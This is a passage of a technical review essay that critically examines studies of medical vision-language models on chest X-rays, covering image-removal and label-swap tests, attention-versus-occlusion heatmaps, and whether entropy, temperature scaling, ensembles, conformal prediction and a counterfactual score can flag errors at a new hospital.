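| LLaVA-Rad with LoRA, PadChest | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

LLaVA-Rad on PadChest is the most extreme case, with the lowest flip rate in the table and 98.5% of its answers both consistent and unchanged when the image is removed. Across all ten rows, the correlation between flip rate and Dangerous share is −0.89. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that training for consistency tends to reduce reliance on the image, and they propose flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%. Seven of the ten rows exceed that limit.

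The PadChest rows come from the March test, where faulty image conversion is the most likely cause of the low accuracy, so these results may reflect damaged images. The problems below would remain even if the images were undamaged.

### How much of the correlation follows from the definitions

An answer counts as Dangerous if it stays the same both when the question is reworded and when the image is removed, so the Dangerous share can't exceed 1 minus the flip rate. Suppose every model kept 70% of its answers without the image, whether or not those answers flipped when the question was reworded. Image reliance would then be the same in every model and unrelated to flips, but the Dangerous share would be 0.7 × (1 − flip rate), and its correlation with the flip rate would be −1. A correlation of −0.89 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off between consistency and image reliance.

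A fairer comparison combines Dangerous and Worst, the two categories of answers that stay the same without the image. Their combined share has a correlation of −0.83 with the flip rate, so a relationship remains. But it depends heavily on two PadChest rows, the released MedGemma (81.7% flips, 42.9% of answers unchanged) and the released LLaVA-Rad (1.5% and 99.3%). Without them, the correlation is −0.49 over eight rows, which could easily be chance. The rows also aren't independent, because each of the five configurations appears twice and three of them are versions of MedGemma.

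In eight of the ten rows, the model gave the same answer after the image was removed more often on questions that never flipped than on questions that did. For MedGemma with adapters in layers 15 to 19 on PadChest, the rates were 95% for questions that never flipped and 41% for those that did. The other two rows show the reverse, including LLaVA-Rad with LoRA on PadChest, where the rates were 60% and 80%.

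Consistency and independence from the image usually go together, but this does not necessarily indicate a fault in the model. An answer with a logit margin near zero can change when anything in the input changes, whether a word or the whole image. A model that reads X-rays well would have such borderline cases too.

LoRA sometimes lowered both the flip rate and the Dangerous share. With the adapter, LLaVA-Rad's flip rate on the Boston questions fell from 30.8% to 21.8%, and its Dangerous share fell from 65.4% to 56.4%.

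### Why a perfect model would fail the 50% limit

A perfect model always gives the right answer when it has the image, so it never flips, and its answer stays the same without the image exactly when its text-only answer is also right. Its Dangerous share therefore equals its text-only accuracy. If its text-only answer is always "yes" and 81% of the cases are positive, 81% of its answers are Dangerous, which is over the 50% limit. On a test set that is half positive, its Dangerous share would be 50%, right at the limit.

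The result is more extreme on the 861 PadChest questions, because the released MedGemma answers 98% of them correctly without the image. A perfect model with the same text-only answers would have a Dangerous share of 98%, about the same as LLaVA-Rad's.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report accuracy for each class, so we can work out how adding the image changed each model's answers on PadChest. The resulting counts are approximate because the reported percentages are rounded.

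| Model on PadChest | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Wrong answers the image corrected | Right answers the image spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 98.0% | 42.3% | 6 of 17 | 486 of 844 |
| Adapters in layers 15–19 | 98.3% | 71.7% | 7 of 15 | 236 of 846 |
| Adapters in all layers | 61.8% | 41.5% | 5 of 329 | 180 of 532 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.0% | 82.6% | 5 of 132 | 0 of 600 |
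| LLaVA-Rad with LoRA | 96.0% | 61.7% | 3 of 29 | 254 of 703 |

For four of the five models, answers that changed when the image was added nearly always changed from right to wrong. Those four models gave 455 Ideal answers on PadChest, of which 13 were right. LLaVA-Rad has the highest Dangerous share, but it is the only model whose accuracy did not drop when the image was added. It still interprets X-rays poorly, because the image corrected only 5 of the 132 errors it made from text alone.

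Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that a habit of answering "yes" can't fully explain the Dangerous answers, because they are also common where the right answer is "no". With adapters in all layers, 100% of answers to "no" questions are Dangerous, compared with 52% for "yes" questions. With adapters in layers 15 to 19, the shares are 76% and 49%. These results rule out a model that says "yes" to every question. But the wording of this set seems to reveal most of the "no" answers, so a perfect model would also match its text-only answers on those questions.

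They also found that the Dangerous share varies by finding. With adapters in layers 15 to 19, it was 95.7% for degenerative changes of the vertebrae, 80.4% for cardiomegaly and 0% for infiltrates (hazy shadows in the lung). They suggest that the model has to use the image for findings that need precise localisation. However, only 7 of this model's 243 answers that changed with the image were right.

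The same flaw affects a training method proposed for future work. It would reward consistency only when the answer differs from the text-only answer, so a model would lose the reward whenever it kept a correct text-only answer. Counting corrected and spoiled answers, as in the table above, avoids this problem because it checks each change against the label.

### The paper's own checks

Sadanandan and Behzadan support the four classes with three more tests, covering all 4,497 combinations of model and question.

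Replacing each X-ray with a black image left 97–100% of the Dangerous answers unchanged. This answers the objection that, when an image is deleted, a model might react only to the shorter input. It does not answer the objection about perfect models, because a black image contains no more diagnostic information than a missing one.

Each X-ray was also replaced with those of five random patients. Between 78% and 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26–77% of Ideal ones. This is stronger evidence because, when a patient has the finding and most of the replacement patients don't, a good model should usually switch from "yes" to "no". A model that keeps answering "yes" after most swaps isn't using the X-ray to detect that finding. If the correct answer was originally "no", however, most random swaps should not change it, and the published ranges don't separate the two cases.

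Their last check uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities of "yes" and "no" change when the image is removed. The mean divergence was 0.12 for Dangerous answers and 1.14 for Ideal ones, and it identified Dangerous answers with an AUROC of 0.76. Some of this separation is automatic, because an answer can't switch from "yes" to "no" unless the probabilities change.

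LLaVA-Rad's result on PadChest is more informative. Its mean divergence was 0.26, although almost no answers changed. The divergence would have that value if, for example, the probability of "yes" were 65% without the image and 95% with it. So the image did affect LLaVA-Rad's scores, but only an AUROC on those scores would show whether it moved them in the right direction.

### Swapping in a patient with the opposite label

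Kale and Bajwa's grounding score is the flip rate after an opposite-label swap minus the flip rate after a mild change to the image. They calculate it only for patients who have the finding, so every swap replaces a sick patient's image with a healthy patient's.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 48.8% | 0.457 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.8% | 42.3% | 0.418 |
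| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 14.7% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 8.9% | 0.075 |

The score clearly separates the two models that can detect disease from the two near chance, but it ranks the better two in the wrong order because it counts a flip from one wrong answer to another as a success. Assuming independent errors, the models' recall and specificity over all seven findings imply that MedGemma would get both patients right in about 48% of pairs and both wrong in 9%, compared with 38% and 14% for Lingshu.

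Kale and Bajwa treat the score, which is the difference between two flip rates, as undefined when a model never flips. The difference would be 0, but a model that flips at random under both changes could also score 0, so they report recall and specificity instead. On SIIM-ACR, Lingshu scored 0.613 and MedGemma 0.396, and the score was undefined for the three models that answered "no" for every image. Kale and Bajwa also omit the score for MedVLM-R1 on ChestX-ray14, where 98.6% of its answers were "no".

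Qwen2.5-VL's 0.075 is an average over seven findings. For pneumothorax, where it always answered "no", no swap could change anything.

Kale and Bajwa also tried a plain grey image but left it out of the score because every model answered "no" to it. The share of answers that stay the same when the grey image replaces the original is therefore just the share of "no" answers to the original. It would be 57.7% for MedGemma and 91.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, and both figures can be calculated from the yes-rates in the table.

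Lotfinia and colleagues tested models on 2,548 yes/no questions about the Boston X-rays, replacing each image with one that had the opposite label, so that the correct answer reversed. One multimodal model answered "yes" whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, but after the swap each gave the same, now wrong, answer to about half of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

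A model that received no images beat two of the multimodal models. On questions that required the image, the best multimodal model led it by only 10.4 points in balanced accuracy. The models fell into the same categories when the team repeated the test on CheXpert, which is some evidence that a model's use of images can carry over from one American hospital to another.

### Grey, shuffled and lookalike images

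How a researcher removes the image can change the result. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared six conditions: the real image, a grey image, an image cut into 32 by 32 pixel patches and shuffled, no image, a corrupted image, and a "hard negative", which is another image that is very similar according to CLIP but has a different correct answer.

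The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. These datasets contain pathology slides, journal figures and several kinds of scan, so chest X-rays are only part of the test. Two of the fine-tuned versions were trained with reinforcement learning, one on text questions and the other on questions with images. The third, CORAL, is the researchers' own model.

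| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

Replacing the image with a grey one and removing it entirely give different estimates of how much the models rely on images, so either baseline alone would have been misleading. With a grey image, each of the four models loses between 11.5 and 13 points, which suggests they rely on images about equally. With no image, the original model loses 22 points and the one trained on image questions loses 4. The original model may answer badly when a question refers to an image that isn't there, in which case the 22-point drop overstates how much it relies on the image.

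CORAL's training uses the same idea as an opposite-label swap. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus 0.5 if the answer changes when a hard negative replaces the image. Accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that CORAL was trained on material from some of the collections used to test it, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them.

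As Zafar and colleagues describe the method, a hard negative only needs a different answer, which may be the answer to a different question. If one X-ray has "yes" for cardiomegaly and a similar one has "no" for pneumothorax, the second patient may still have cardiomegaly, in which case the model would be wrong to change its answer. Some pairs have a CLIP similarity of 1.00, which suggests that they could be the same image with two questions. In multiple-choice sets, two images can also have different answers merely because the right option was A in one question and C in the other.

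The clearest result for CORAL is a fall from 14% to 6% in what Zafar and colleagues call the visual hallucination rate, the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it scores 0, the best possible value.

CORAL seems to have moved partly in that direction. Shuffling the image left 70% of its answers unchanged, compared with 52% for the original model. The share of questions it got right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one fell from 26.8% to 22.5%, calculated from the published rates. CORAL also got fewer questions wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. Zafar and colleagues report the 70% as an unfavourable result.

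The paper also defines a visual benefit rate, the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. In all four rows, the published rate equals the difference between the two accuracies. Under the definition, that could happen only if no model got a question right without the image and wrong with it. This is hard to believe, because models get 6% to 16% of questions right without an image and wrong with a shuffled one. The column therefore probably shows the net difference.

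In a separate test with 500 questions from each of ten collections, replacing the image with a similar one lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak visual grounding in medicine. But accuracy on the medical questions had less room to fall, since even a grey image lowers it by only about 12 points. CLIP, which rated the similarity of the images, also learned mostly from everyday pictures, and two X-rays that it rates as very similar may well have the same correct answer.

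### When the model also has the report

In practice a VLM may receive the radiologist's report along with the X-ray. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how the report affects the model's reliance on the image. They asked MedGemma 27B to answer 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 Boston X-rays from 293 patients, 44,786 questions in all. They then repeated every question with the same report but a different X-ray, usually an earlier or later one of the same patient.

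The answer changed in 4.26% of trials when the model had the report and in 20.94% when it did not, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% interval 15.6 to 17.7). The difference ranged from about 13 to 20 points in three models from other families (two sizes of Qwen3.5 and one LLaVA-NeXT).

A low flip rate isn't necessarily a fault here, because after the swap the report describes one X-ray, the model receives another, and the prompt doesn't specify which to trust. An expert's report is usually the better source. But the result does mean that a hospital can't use image reliance measured without reports to predict how the same model will behave when reports are included.

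Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also tested which part of the report matters, using one question per X-ray and a slightly different prompt.

| Text given with the X-ray | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1% |
| Standard clinical phrases of the same length | 7.1% |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
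| Report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6% |

The sentences that contain the answer seem to account for most of the effect. Neutral prose and standard phrases reduced the changes a little, but the report without its sentences on the finding did not. Warning the model that the report might be wrong hardly helped, with the answer changing in 1.50% of trials with the warning and 1.22% without it.

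When the image was swapped, MedGemma changed its answer in 20.94% of trials. A perfect reader of X-rays would have done so about as often, because the swap changed the label for the finding in 9,347 trials (20.9%). But MedGemma often changed the wrong answers, so the similar rate doesn't show that it read the images accurately. With the image and no report, its balanced accuracy was 0.665 under the team's original prompt, and for five of the 14 questions it answered "yes" at least 97.8% of the time.

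When the model had the report, its answer changed in 4.3% of trials where the new X-ray had a different label and 4.8% of trials where the label was the same. The few changes in its answers therefore didn't depend on whether the diagnosis had changed.

Counting only changed answers misses much of the image's effect. When the prompt included the report, the logit margin moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, but only 4.7% of answers changed.

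Accuracy is harder to interpret in this study because the labels were extracted from the same reports the model was given. Balanced accuracy was 0.770 with the report alone and fell to 0.717 when the X-ray was added. The image may have misled the model, or it may have shown something that the report, and therefore the label, left out. All the trials with reports come from one hospital whose images are in MedGemma's training data, so the study doesn't test what happens at a new hospital.

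### Hiding parts of the X-ray

Removing the whole image can't show which part of it an answer depends on. Developers often illustrate that dependence with an attention heatmap, which colours each part of the image by the weight the model gave it while processing the question. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 200 PadChest images. On questions where the answer flipped, 8.4% of the attention fell inside the box, compared with 14.2% on questions where it didn't. They suggest that answers flip when the model fails to attend to the evidence.

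That reading assumes that attention marks the evidence, and their later work casts doubt on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested the assumption by occlusion:

1. Divide the X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 squares.
2. Cover one square with grey and record how much the logit margin drops.
3. Repeat for all 256 squares, which gives a map of the regions that affect the answer.
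4. Rank the squares by this map and by attention, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Faithful heatmaps would give a strongly positive correlation. On PadChest it was −0.098 for the released MedGemma 4B, −0.050 with adapters in layers 15 to 19 and −0.168 with adapters in all layers. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model tested on a coarser grid, had −0.117. All four correlations are reliably below zero but so weak that attention barely predicts which squares matter. On 300 VinDr-CXR questions, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Four other heatmap methods gave at best weak positive correlations on PadChest, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, gave about 0.01.

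Hiding squares of the image barely affected LLaVA-Rad, and 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image. Its positive correlation of 0.137 would look like the best result only if read alone.

The released MedGemma's attention was also not concentrated in the radiologists' boxes. On 637 PadChest images, the boxes contained 3.7% of the strongest attention, compared with 4.2% for the same boxes moved to the wrong place and about 5% for randomly placed boxes. The occlusion map had 14.8% of its weight inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% for attention, so the model was responding to the right area more than its attention heatmap indicated.

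Sadanandan and Behzadan say that two ordinary X-ray classifiers pass the tests that the VLMs fail, and they take this as proof that the tests work. The published figures only partly support this. On CheXlocalize, a set of X-rays on which radiologists outlined the findings, 20.9% of the weight in the heatmap of the classifier DenseNet121 fell inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma heatmap.

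In another test, they revealed the image piece by piece in the order given by the heatmap. DenseNet121's order beat a random order by 0.024, and the largest difference among the VLMs was the same size. The main result is the correlation between attention and occlusion, but no such correlation has been published for either classifier, so it's unclear how high it would be for a model known to read X-rays well. Hiding one square may also have little effect when a finding covers several, because the rest of the finding remains visible.

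CheXagent doesn't expose its attention in a usable form, so it was tested more directly by covering the radiologist's box, then a random region of the same size, and comparing the drops in the logit margin. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the margin by 0.57 more than covering the random region, and blurring the box lowered it by 0.69 more than blurring the random region. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.10.

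The same specialist model therefore depended on the marked region in the Vietnamese X-rays and showed no detectable dependence on it in the Spanish ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to annotation style, which suits the model in only one of the datasets. The radiological findings also differ between the datasets, and the size of the boxes and the model's familiarity with the images may differ too. Badly converted PadChest files would also produce the Spanish result, since covering part of a nearly black image changes little.

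A hospital can't assume that a model that used the right part of the X-ray elsewhere will do the same on the hospital's own images. To test this by covering the relevant region, a radiologist has to draw boxes around it first. Swapping in an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label requires only labelled patients, and a few hundred pairs are enough to reveal a model that ignores the image.

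## Whether confidence scores warn of errors and flips at a new site

Testing a model by swapping or covering X-rays takes extra runs and usually labelled patients. Confidence requires neither, because a hospital can calculate it from the same "yes" and "no" scores that decide the answer. If confidence is low for answers that are wrong or that rewording would change, clinicians can check those answers and rely more on the rest.

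### Entropy and the size of the margin

A common measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy. If p is the probability of "yes" and m is the logit margin, then

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p = sigmoid(m).

Entropy peaks at 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the margin m is zero. Its slope with respect to m is −m × p(1 − p), so it falls as m moves away from zero in either direction. Sorting cases from highest to lowest entropy therefore gives the same order as sorting them from smallest to largest absolute margin, and any AUROC is the same whichever score is used.

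In this made-up example, one rewording adds 1.2 to every margin and another subtracts 1.2.

| Patient | Margin | p(yes) | Entropy | Margins after rewording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.6 and −0.8 | No |
| B | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.2 and −2.2 | No |
| C | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 4.2 and 1.8 | Yes |
| D | −5.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.8 and −6.2 | Yes |

Only A and B flip, because only their margins are within 1.2 of zero. Withholding the two answers with the highest entropy removes both flips and A's error, but it also removes B's correct answer and leaves D's error, the most confident answer of the four.

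Entropy predicts flips only if rewording a question changes the margin by less than margins differ between patients. *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), the April version of their entropy paper, gives an example where this condition fails. On the 98 Boston questions, entropy predicted the flips of MedGemma 4B as released with an AUROC of 0.518, no better than chance. The questions that flipped had an average entropy of 0.153, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.3, so rewording must often have changed the margin by a large amount. Consistency training reduces these changes, and with the adapter the AUROC on the same questions was 0.807.

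### What entropy caught on the Spanish X-rays

The August version of the paper has the best results for a new hospital. Sadanandan and Behzadan adapted layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma 4B on Boston X-rays. On the 861 PadChest questions, the adapted model's entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823. When they withheld the 20% of answers with the highest entropy, the error rate among the rest was 3.3%, down from 8.6%.

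The model made about 74 errors, and about 51 of them were among the 172 withheld answers. Withholding 172 answers at random would have removed about 15 errors. About 23 errors remained among the 689 answers that were not withheld. About 121 of the withheld answers were correct, so a clinician reviewing all 172 would find an error in about three of every ten.

A hospital can withhold the least certain fifth of answers without labels, but it needs labels to count the remaining errors. In April, when the questions were the same but the images were probably badly converted, withholding a fifth lowered the error rate only from 28.3% to 21.6%. Even the most certain tenth of answers, with margins above about 2.2, had a flip rate of 26.4%. Some of those flips may be correct answers to exclusion questions, but the rate still suggests that a large margin does not guarantee a stable answer.

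Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured calibration before and after temperature scaling, which divides every margin by a constant T:

p(yes) = sigmoid(m / T).

A temperature T above 1 moves probabilities closer to 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. In the August test, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 11.1% to 3.6%. Before scaling, the model must have been underconfident on at least some answers. If it had been overconfident throughout, its calibration error could not have exceeded its error rate of 8.6%, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

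Temperature scaling changes neither the answers nor their ranking by confidence, so it can't improve the prediction of errors or flips. The temperature was also chosen using labelled PadChest questions, so the 3.6% shows what a hospital can achieve with local labels, not how well calibrated the model would be when first installed.

### A better flip score from a worse model

LLaVA-Rad as released answers "yes" for nearly every patient, so its answers are clinically useless. It still reached a flip-prediction AUROC of 0.95 on PadChest in the August version, compared with 0.823 for the adapted MedGemma. Most of its margins are far above zero, so the few answers that flip have unusually small margins, and entropy identifies them easily.

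Entropy also identified LLaVA-Rad's errors in April, with an AUROC of 0.953. Almost all its errors were "yes" answers where the right answer was "no", so the high AUROC means that its margins were usually lower on questions whose right answer was "no" than on those whose right answer was "yes". The model therefore seems to rank the questions usefully but place the cut-off between "yes" and "no" badly. The ranking may come from the text rather than the image, because removing the image changed almost none of its answers.

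A hospital that compares models by how well entropy predicts their flips should first compare their balanced accuracy.

### Five adapters that differ only in their random seed

The 8.6% error rate comes from one training run. The five runs mentioned earlier differ only in the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples, yet their accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92% in the August version. The adapter in the main results, at 91.4%, is near the top of that range, so its results show what the method can achieve rather than what to expect from a single run.

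The April version gives separate results for each seed on PadChest.

| Seed | Accuracy | Disagreement with seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78.7% | – |
| 123 | 44.6% | 34.1% |
| 2024 | 33.9% | 44.8% |
| 789 | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| 456 | 21.2% | 57.5% |

In every row, the gap in accuracy between seed 42 and the other adapter equals the rate at which they disagreed, so seed 42 must have been right on practically every question where the two differed. This is probably because all five adapters answered "no" to most of the "no" questions and differed mainly in how many "yes" questions they missed. The worst adapter's 21.2% is close to the 19% that always answering "no" would score. The seeds may therefore have shifted the margins relative to zero much more than they changed how the margins ranked the questions. An AUROC for each adapter's margins would show whether the ranking changed, but the April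 version doesn't report one.

Averaging the probabilities from several models, together called an ensemble, is a standard way to make them more reliable. It works when the models make different mistakes, because the correct majority outweighs the model that is wrong. On the Boston questions, averaging the five adapters' probabilities lowered the Brier score from 0.132 to 0.102. It also raised the share of questions that the model could answer with at most 5% errors from 51% to 66%. Both improvements are uncertain because there were only 98 questions.

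On PadChest, four of the five adapters made the same mistakes. If one adapter gives a patient with the disease a 0.8 probability of "yes" and the other four give 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the ensemble wrongly answers "no". Averaging the probabilities gave an accuracy of 34.2%, less than half that of the best adapter. Averaging the margins gave 34.0%, and a majority vote gave 34.8%. In the August version, the individual adapters are more accurate, but averaging their predictions still fails on PadChest.

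The April version also reports that the ensemble's entropy was lower on questions that flipped than on stable ones, with an AUROC of 0.377, but it counted flips in the single adapter's answers. When Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the paraphrase answers with the ensemble's own answers instead, the AUROC was 0.636.

A hospital without labels can still find a minimum average error rate by training several adapters, because the f/2 bound also applies to disagreement between two models. For seeds 42 and 456, that minimum is 28.8%. The hospital can't tell from disagreement which adapter to trust, and the majority was wrong on PadChest.

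### How many cases the model can answer

In selective prediction, a model withholds its uncertain answers. Researchers often summarise the results by coverage, the largest share of cases the model can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. In the April test on PadChest, with a 5% limit, coverage was 7.3% with ordinary entropy, 16.7% after temperature scaling and 21.5% with Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model ten times, randomly switching off 5% of the adapter's inputs each time, and averages the probabilities.

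Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend dropout where safety matters most, because it triples the coverage. But leaving out some questions can change coverage by nine points. Temperature scaling can't change the order of the cases, so it must have the same coverage as ordinary entropy on the same questions. Its coverage was 16.7% instead of 7.3% because the researchers set aside 15% of the questions to choose the temperature and measured coverage on the rest.

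Coverage at a 5% error limit is unstable because a few errors can decide it. With ordinary entropy, the 173 most certain answers included nine errors (5.2%). One fewer error would have brought them under the limit and raised coverage from 7.3% to at least 20%. Averaged over all coverage levels, dropout and ordinary entropy had the same error rate, 14.8%. The ten dropout runs also hardly differed, so dropout's advantage at the 5% limit may be luck.

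Conformal prediction appears to offer a firmer guarantee. It uses labelled cases from the new hospital to set how improbable an answer must be before the model rules it out. The model then outputs "yes", "no" or both, and this output includes the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The guarantee holds on average across new patients who resemble the labelled ones.

On PadChest, the set contained the right answer in 95.2% of cases, as intended. The model gave a single answer in only 44.1% of cases and returned both answers in the rest. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the errors were among the single answers. About 11% of the single answers were wrong (4.8 divided by 44.1), more than twice the 5% that a clinician might expect from a 95% guarantee.

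### Confident answers without the right image

All these methods depend on errors having small margins, but some errors have large ones. In Kale and Bajwa's study, Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax with an average margin of −3.91, which corresponds to 98% confidence in "no". *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stable wrongness" for errors that stay confident and repeatable even without the right image.

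They tested seven models on the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and a similar collection, VQA-Med-2019. They kept each question the same but removed the image, replaced it with a black one or swapped in a random image from the same collection. The table shows averages over the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

| Image | Accuracy | Confidence | Share of "yes" | Same answer as with the real image |
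|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.2% | 0.871 | 48.7% | – |
| None | 54.4% | 0.790 | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black | 54.0% | 0.794 | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Random | 56.0% | 0.901 | 29.4% | 61.9% |

When the models have no usable image, their accuracy drops by about 22 points but their confidence stays near 0.79. They are more confident with another patient's image than with the correct one. High confidence is therefore no evidence that an answer depends on the patient's own image.

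The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. Two unrelated sets of yes/no answers with these shares of "yes" would agree about half the time. Agreement of 57% to 62% is only 7 to 12 points above that, so the models changed many of their answers when the image changed. The table also combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many errors were stable.

### Why repeated sampling misses these errors

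Another way to measure confidence is to have the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used 20 answers per question. To find answers that don't depend on the image, they also compared answers to the original image with answers to a slightly altered one. They combined the two measures into a method called hallucination-aware calibration (HAC).

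On a yes/no question, repeated sampling mostly gives a rough estimate of a probability that the model's scores already provide. If the model samples from its own probabilities, a margin of 4 makes each answer "yes" with probability 0.982, and all 20 answers agree about 70% of the time. Margins of 6 and 8 also usually give 20 identical answers, so distinguishing these cases requires the margin itself.

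Byun and colleagues found that adding the margin helped considerably for two of three models. The table gives the AUROC for identifying errors on yes/no questions pooled from the same three collections.

| Model | Agreement alone | Agreement and altered images | Agreement and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.551 | 0.639 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.607 |

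### The counterfactual score, step by step

Wu and colleagues propose Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), a score that measures how much an answer depends on the image.

1. Ask the question with the real image and record the answer and its probability.
2. Ask it four more times, with no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred image.
3. For each altered input, record how much the log probability of the original answer changed, how much its lead over the other answer changed, how probable it still is, and whether it is still the model's answer.
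4. Summarise these measurements in nine numbers: the mean, maximum and minimum of the first two, the mean and maximum of the third, and the share of altered inputs that left the answer the same.
5. Give the nine numbers to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs the risk that the original answer is wrong.

The regression has to learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Wu and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every part.

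The most useful of the four measurements is the change in the lead. If M is the score of the original answer minus the score of the other answer, then

change in lead = M(altered image) − M(real image).

Suppose a model answers "yes" for two patients, each with a margin of 4. Both answers have the same entropy. Removing the image changes the first patient's margin by −0.5, to 3.5, and the second's by −5, to −1. The first answer hardly depends on the image, so CAS would normally give it a higher risk than the second.

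CAS identified errors with an average AUROC of 0.736 across the 21 combinations, compared with 0.575 for the best single version of HAC. When Wu and colleagues chose the best version of HAC separately for each combination, its average rose to 0.586. CAS scored higher in all 21, but for MedGemma 4B the margin of error around the difference included zero on all three datasets.

CAS also flagged errors when the sampled answers mostly agreed. Wu and colleagues split the answers into high-risk and low-risk groups at each method's median risk. Among the answers that HAC rated low-risk, 31.8% of those that CAS rated high-risk were wrong, compared with 11.1% of those that CAS also rated low-risk.

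Whether the answer stayed the same without the image barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.538). A good model often keeps a correct answer without the image, as a perfect model would in Sadanandan and Behzadan's "Dangerous" class. The altered images changed the answer more often in the fifth of answers that CAS rated riskiest than in the fifth it rated safest.

### Whether the counterfactual score adds to the margin

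Wu and colleagues compare CAS with several sampling-based methods and with asking the model whether its answer is true, but not with entropy or the margin. This is a serious gap because the change in lead includes the original margin. If the model has no preference without an image, M(altered image) is zero and the change in lead is minus the original margin, so it ranks the answers in the same order as entropy.

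The reported figures suggest that this accounts for much of the result. The average change in lead was −7.6 for the safest fifth of answers and −1.1 for the riskiest fifth. With the altered images, the original answer had an average probability of 0.60 in the safest fifth and 0.52 in the riskiest, so neither group had a strong average preference left. Most of the difference in the change therefore probably comes from the safest group's larger leads with the real image, and entropy may also flag many of the answers that CAS flags.

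Byun and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-VL-8B, agreement combined with the margin reached an AUROC of 0.789, while CAS averaged 0.767 over the three collections. For InternVL3-8B, agreement combined with the margin reached 0.740 and CAS averaged 0.809. The comparison is rough because Byun and colleagues pooled the questions before calculating the AUROC. Still, CAS has a much smaller lead here than it has over HAC, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it has no lead.

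The two lines of research are compatible. Entropy finds errors near the decision boundary, which are often the answers that rewording can change, but it misses errors with a large margin. CAS can catch those whose margin stays large when the image is removed. Neither method would catch errors where the model confidently misreads the X-ray itself. If a model confidently mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, its margin is large with the image and shrinks without it, and CAS treats that pattern as a sign of reliability.

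Wu and colleagues always trained and tested CAS within the same dataset, so they did not test whether it works at a new hospital. Byun and colleagues fitted HAC on one collection and tested it on the others, and it made little difference which collection they used for fitting. That is mildly encouraging for CAS, but CAS has ten fitted values and HAC has three. A hospital refitting CAS would also need enough errors to fit it on. At the adapted MedGemma's error rate of 8.6%, 100 labelled answers would contain about nine errors.
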